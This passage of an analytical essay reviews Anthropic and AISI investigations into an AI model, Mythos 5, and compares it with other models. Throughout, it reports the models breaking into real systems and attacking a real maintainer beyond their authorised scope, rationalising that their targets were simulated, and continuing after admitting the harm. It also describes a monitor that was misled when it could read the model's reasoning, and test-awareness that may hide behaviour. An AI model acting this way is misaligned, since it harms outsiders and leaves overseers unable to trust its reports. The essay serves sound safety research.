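These results can be reconciled if the model stops only when the probability it assigns to its target being real passes some threshold, say 50%. Evidence that raises the probability from 2% to 20% would then make the model mention the risk without changing what it does, while a plain statement of fact would push the probability past the threshold and stop it. On this account, the model's beliefs do affect its actions, but it will accept a substantial risk of harming strangers for the sake of an exercise. Thinking that the target was probably not real would not excuse this, just as it would not excuse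 a driver who thought there was a one in five chance that a shape in the road was a person and drove on.

The blunt line might also have worked because, in an exercise, "not a replica" can sound like a warning that the server is off limits. Researchers could test this by adding that the server was real and that its owner had agreed to take part. If Mythos 5 then went ahead, the original line would have worked because Mythos 5 took it to mean that it lacked permission, not because it learned that the server was real.

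Anthropic next tested whether Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started. Near points where the model had taken harmful actions, researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between the message and the next action:

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
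| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" because a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to override a clear instruction. The wording of the reminder stayed the same, so a misunderstanding of the scope cannot explain the decline. But the rate may have fallen because language models give more weight to recent text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting three turns of unrelated material between the reminder and the action and checking whether the rate still fell to 40%.

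### Two models with different faults

Anthropic's September assessment also covers an incident in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. Unlike Mythos 5, it wrote openly that the website and its users were real. When researchers asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. Its mistake was about permission, so evidence that the company was real should have affected its behaviour differently from evidence about permission. The table shows how often it acted against the real company in resampled runs.

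| Change to the transcript | Any action | Changing data, scanning or trying to bypass logins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner saying that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 therefore responded to a relevant reason when it came across one, but it rarely looked for one. In its reasoning, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission to attack in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had.

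A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a sealed replica. It then broke into another organisation's system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Resampling made that ending, which looks like a sincere mistake followed by a correction, less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The rate fell to zero when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and rose to 100% when they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. Evidence that the company was real affected the model's actions, but the model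 backed off reliably only when its reasoning already contained that conclusion.

The research model also interpreted evidence selectively, though less than Mythos 5 did. During its deliberation, it read 31% of what it found as signs that the situation was real, while a separate instance that saw each item alone read 66% that way. When researchers gave it a command for ending the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. A model that wanted to attack would have had no reason to give up, so the result suggests that pressure to complete an impossible task contributed to its attack.

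### Reading the activations

The answers and edited transcripts do not show whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it did not write down. Anthropic used two tools to look for such doubts.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, but it converts activations into a paragraph of ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths, then tries to rebuild the activations from that text. The text is much easier to read, but Anthropic warns that it sometimes contains made-up claims.

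The template lens, or T-lens, gives a score to a single word. To build the template for "perhaps", researchers collect the model's activations from every place in a large body of text where "perhaps" comes next, and average them. Then

score for "perhaps" = similarity between the current activation and that average

A high score means the model is in a state like the one that usually comes before "perhaps", even if it writes something else. The method cannot produce a made-up story, but it cannot show what "perhaps" would have referred to.

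In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the T-lens showed raised scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. The sentences contained no such words. The higher rate is consistent with hidden doubt, but the difference is small. If the control rate is a fair guide, about seven in ten of these signals would have appeared without any special doubt about the simulation.

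In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA's text indicated that something was real, although the model's nearby reasoning did not use the word "real" or question the simulation. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA's text described a real payment page that had just loaded.

This could mean that the model privately judged the page to be real. But the page was real and looked real, so the model's activations would contain information about a realistic payment page whatever the model concluded. "Real" might also mean only that the page had loaded properly instead of showing an error. It would help to compare these NLA outputs with those from the model's work inside the practice network, where it was right to say that everything was simulated. If the NLA also produced "real" for 19% of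 those actions, the signal would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

Anthropic also ran the NLA on 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. It counted an answer as a sign of rationalisation only if at least three of five NLA readings mentioned rationalisation at ten or more tokens, and 103 answers (4%) qualified. One reading described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

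Anthropic itself offers an innocent interpretation, that the NLA may simply have described the text. In these answers the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued afterwards. In the research model, the same kind of signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the model continued, and never reliably in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison does not rule out the innocent interpretation, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing. A better control would be an honest and correct argument for going ahead, such as one the model writes in an exercise that really is simulated.

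Anthropic regards the internal results as inconclusive by themselves and as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because the internal results support the same conclusion as the behavioural results but would provide little support for it on their own.

### Which methods to trust

Anthropic says in practice it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability, since both depend on implementation details.

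This ranking is surprising, because reading the chain of thought led Anthropic to its mistaken explanation in July. Experience can help a researcher understand what a model wrote, but not judge whether it was true. One of Anthropic's monitors, another language model that looks for dangerous behaviour after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident when it could see the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it could not. With the reasoning visible, the monitor had also accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

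The ranking is easier to defend for comparisons. Anthropic has the most confidence in results that compare the same measurement across conditions, because an error in the measurement tends to affect both sides. Most of the useful findings about Mythos 5 are comparisons of this kind, including the private note, the edited evidence and the scope reminders. They all use the model's words or actions, but none requires trusting any single statement.

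### Editing the model's own notes

AISI investigated the maintainer incident using a different method. Long runs rely on compaction, which replaces the record with a summary that serves as the model's notes on what it has done and plans to do. In this case, the original notes called the real people "personas". After compaction, the model could read its earlier guess as an established fact.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious change and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed details that Mythos 5 had treated as evidence of a simulation, and others stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets or that the attack would affect real people. They restarted the model and let it run for up to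 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with instructions to leave the maintainer alone and undo what the model had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%.

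The prohibition therefore prevented most attacks, although the facts that justified it had prevented none. Opus 4.7 also responded more to a ban than to evidence that a business was real. A person who cared about the maintainer would not have attacked after reading that it would hurt them, even without a ban.

One weakness of the experiment is that the edited summary still listed the attack among its ranked next steps, so the model had notes that the attack would harm outsiders alongside a plan that included it. Testing a summary with the facts corrected and the plan removed would show how much of the behaviour came from following the plan. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that instructions about scope would usually come from the user or the system prompt.

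The size of the gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. When researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where the models said it would. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so in many runs the model may have formed a view about harm only when asked.

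Järviniemi and colleagues' main evidence of motivated reasoning was the arguments Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real developers have such files. Another was the circular argument that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. In 12% of answers, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

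All of these arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. By itself this is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and a model that concluded so had good arguments available and less need of invalid ones. However, Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, and it gave more of them as its attack went on. Opus 5, acting as a judge, found that the new evidence in these runs pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 cases, and towards one in a single case.

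### Why did newer models attack less?

Both organisations found that Anthropic's later models attacked less often than Mythos 5. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic built its own simulated exercise and recorded how often a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into another organisation's system.

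| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

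Anthropic has some experimental support. It had left certain training exercises out of Mythos 5 because it suspected they made the model lazy. These exercises presented impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Later it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and finished training it with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Both had started from about 5.2.

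Some evidence also supports AISI's explanation. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of the AISI exercises that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that models which suspected a test generally did not attack. Anthropic's training experiment does not rule out this explanation, because practice on impossible tasks could teach a model to recognise a trap as well as to respect a boundary.

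Another kind of awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. In 89% of the AISI exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. The rate of harmful actions can therefore understate or overstate how dangerous a model is, and both errors can occur in the same set of exercises.

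Mythos 5 was also worse than its predecessors, which the phrase "newer models improved" tends to obscure. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, below both of the newer models in the table. Greater awareness of tests cannot easily explain why Mythos 5 did worse than both earlier and later models. The missing training exercises might explain it, and so might its ability. AISI found that Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for not completing an attack, and a more capable model meets fewer such obstacles.

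Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by suppressing a newer model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic has done in other evaluations. If attacks stayed rare, better training would be the more likely cause of the improvement, but if they returned to something like Mythos 5's rate, the improvement would be largely due to the newer model recognising that it was being tested.

Both organisations have also involved METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing the transcripts of the maintainer incident. An outside review is valuable because Anthropic was assessing its own model and AISI was assessing a failure in its own testing.

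### Four explanations of the attacks

The possible explanations are a sincere false belief, motivated reasoning, indifference to harm and momentum from earlier actions. They can overlap, because a model might reason its way to a convenient conclusion and then sincerely believe it, as people do.

A sincere false belief would explain why Mythos 5 abandoned its route to PyPI after a plain statement that the server was real, and why it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. This explanation fits the model's behaviour at publication, when it almost never acknowledged a risk, much better than its behaviour while deciding, when it usually acknowledged one if asked. It also fits the maintainer incident poorly, unless the model did not take in its corrected notes, which is unlikely given its correct answers to questions.

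The same plain statement is evidence against complete indifference, since a model that did not care at all would have carried on. Partial indifference has better support. Mythos 5 continued when it rated the danger as small and when signs that its environment was real became hard to ignore, and it never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic found five places where the model noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though none concerned a harmful action. Recklessness describes this better than indifference, because the model gave the risk some weight but far too little.

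Momentum clearly made stopping harder. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of one finding about the maintainer incident, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. However, momentum cannot explain why Mythos 5 chose the attack in the first place, and it does not affect every model equally. When Anthropic placed other models in the Mythos 5 transcript just before it committed to the upload, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always held back on the next turn. Mythos 5 held back only about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine models. The others were continuing Mythos 5's work rather than their own, which may have made it easier to stop, but the same history clearly did not lead every model to continue.

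That leaves motivated reasoning, which explains more of the evidence than any of the others. It accounts for the difference between the fresh instances and the run, the withdrawn admissions and the growing number of bad arguments. But a fixed tendency to assume that everything is simulated would produce some of the same results, and nobody has yet separated the two. Researchers could do so by giving Mythos 5 a harmless task that counts only if the websites are live, such as checking which shops are open, along with ambiguous evidence about whether they are live. A model that reasons towards whatever conclusion lets it finish would argue that the sites are real, while one with a fixed tendency would still call them simulated.

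Even if motivated reasoning is the right explanation, Mythos 5 did not necessarily know the truth and hide it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Its attitude to the claim that its targets were simulated was closer to what Bratman calls acceptance than to belief. It treated the claim as settled while the task required it, defended it when challenged and was more willing to doubt it in private. It is therefore too simple to say either that the model believed the internet was a simulation or that it knew the internet was real.
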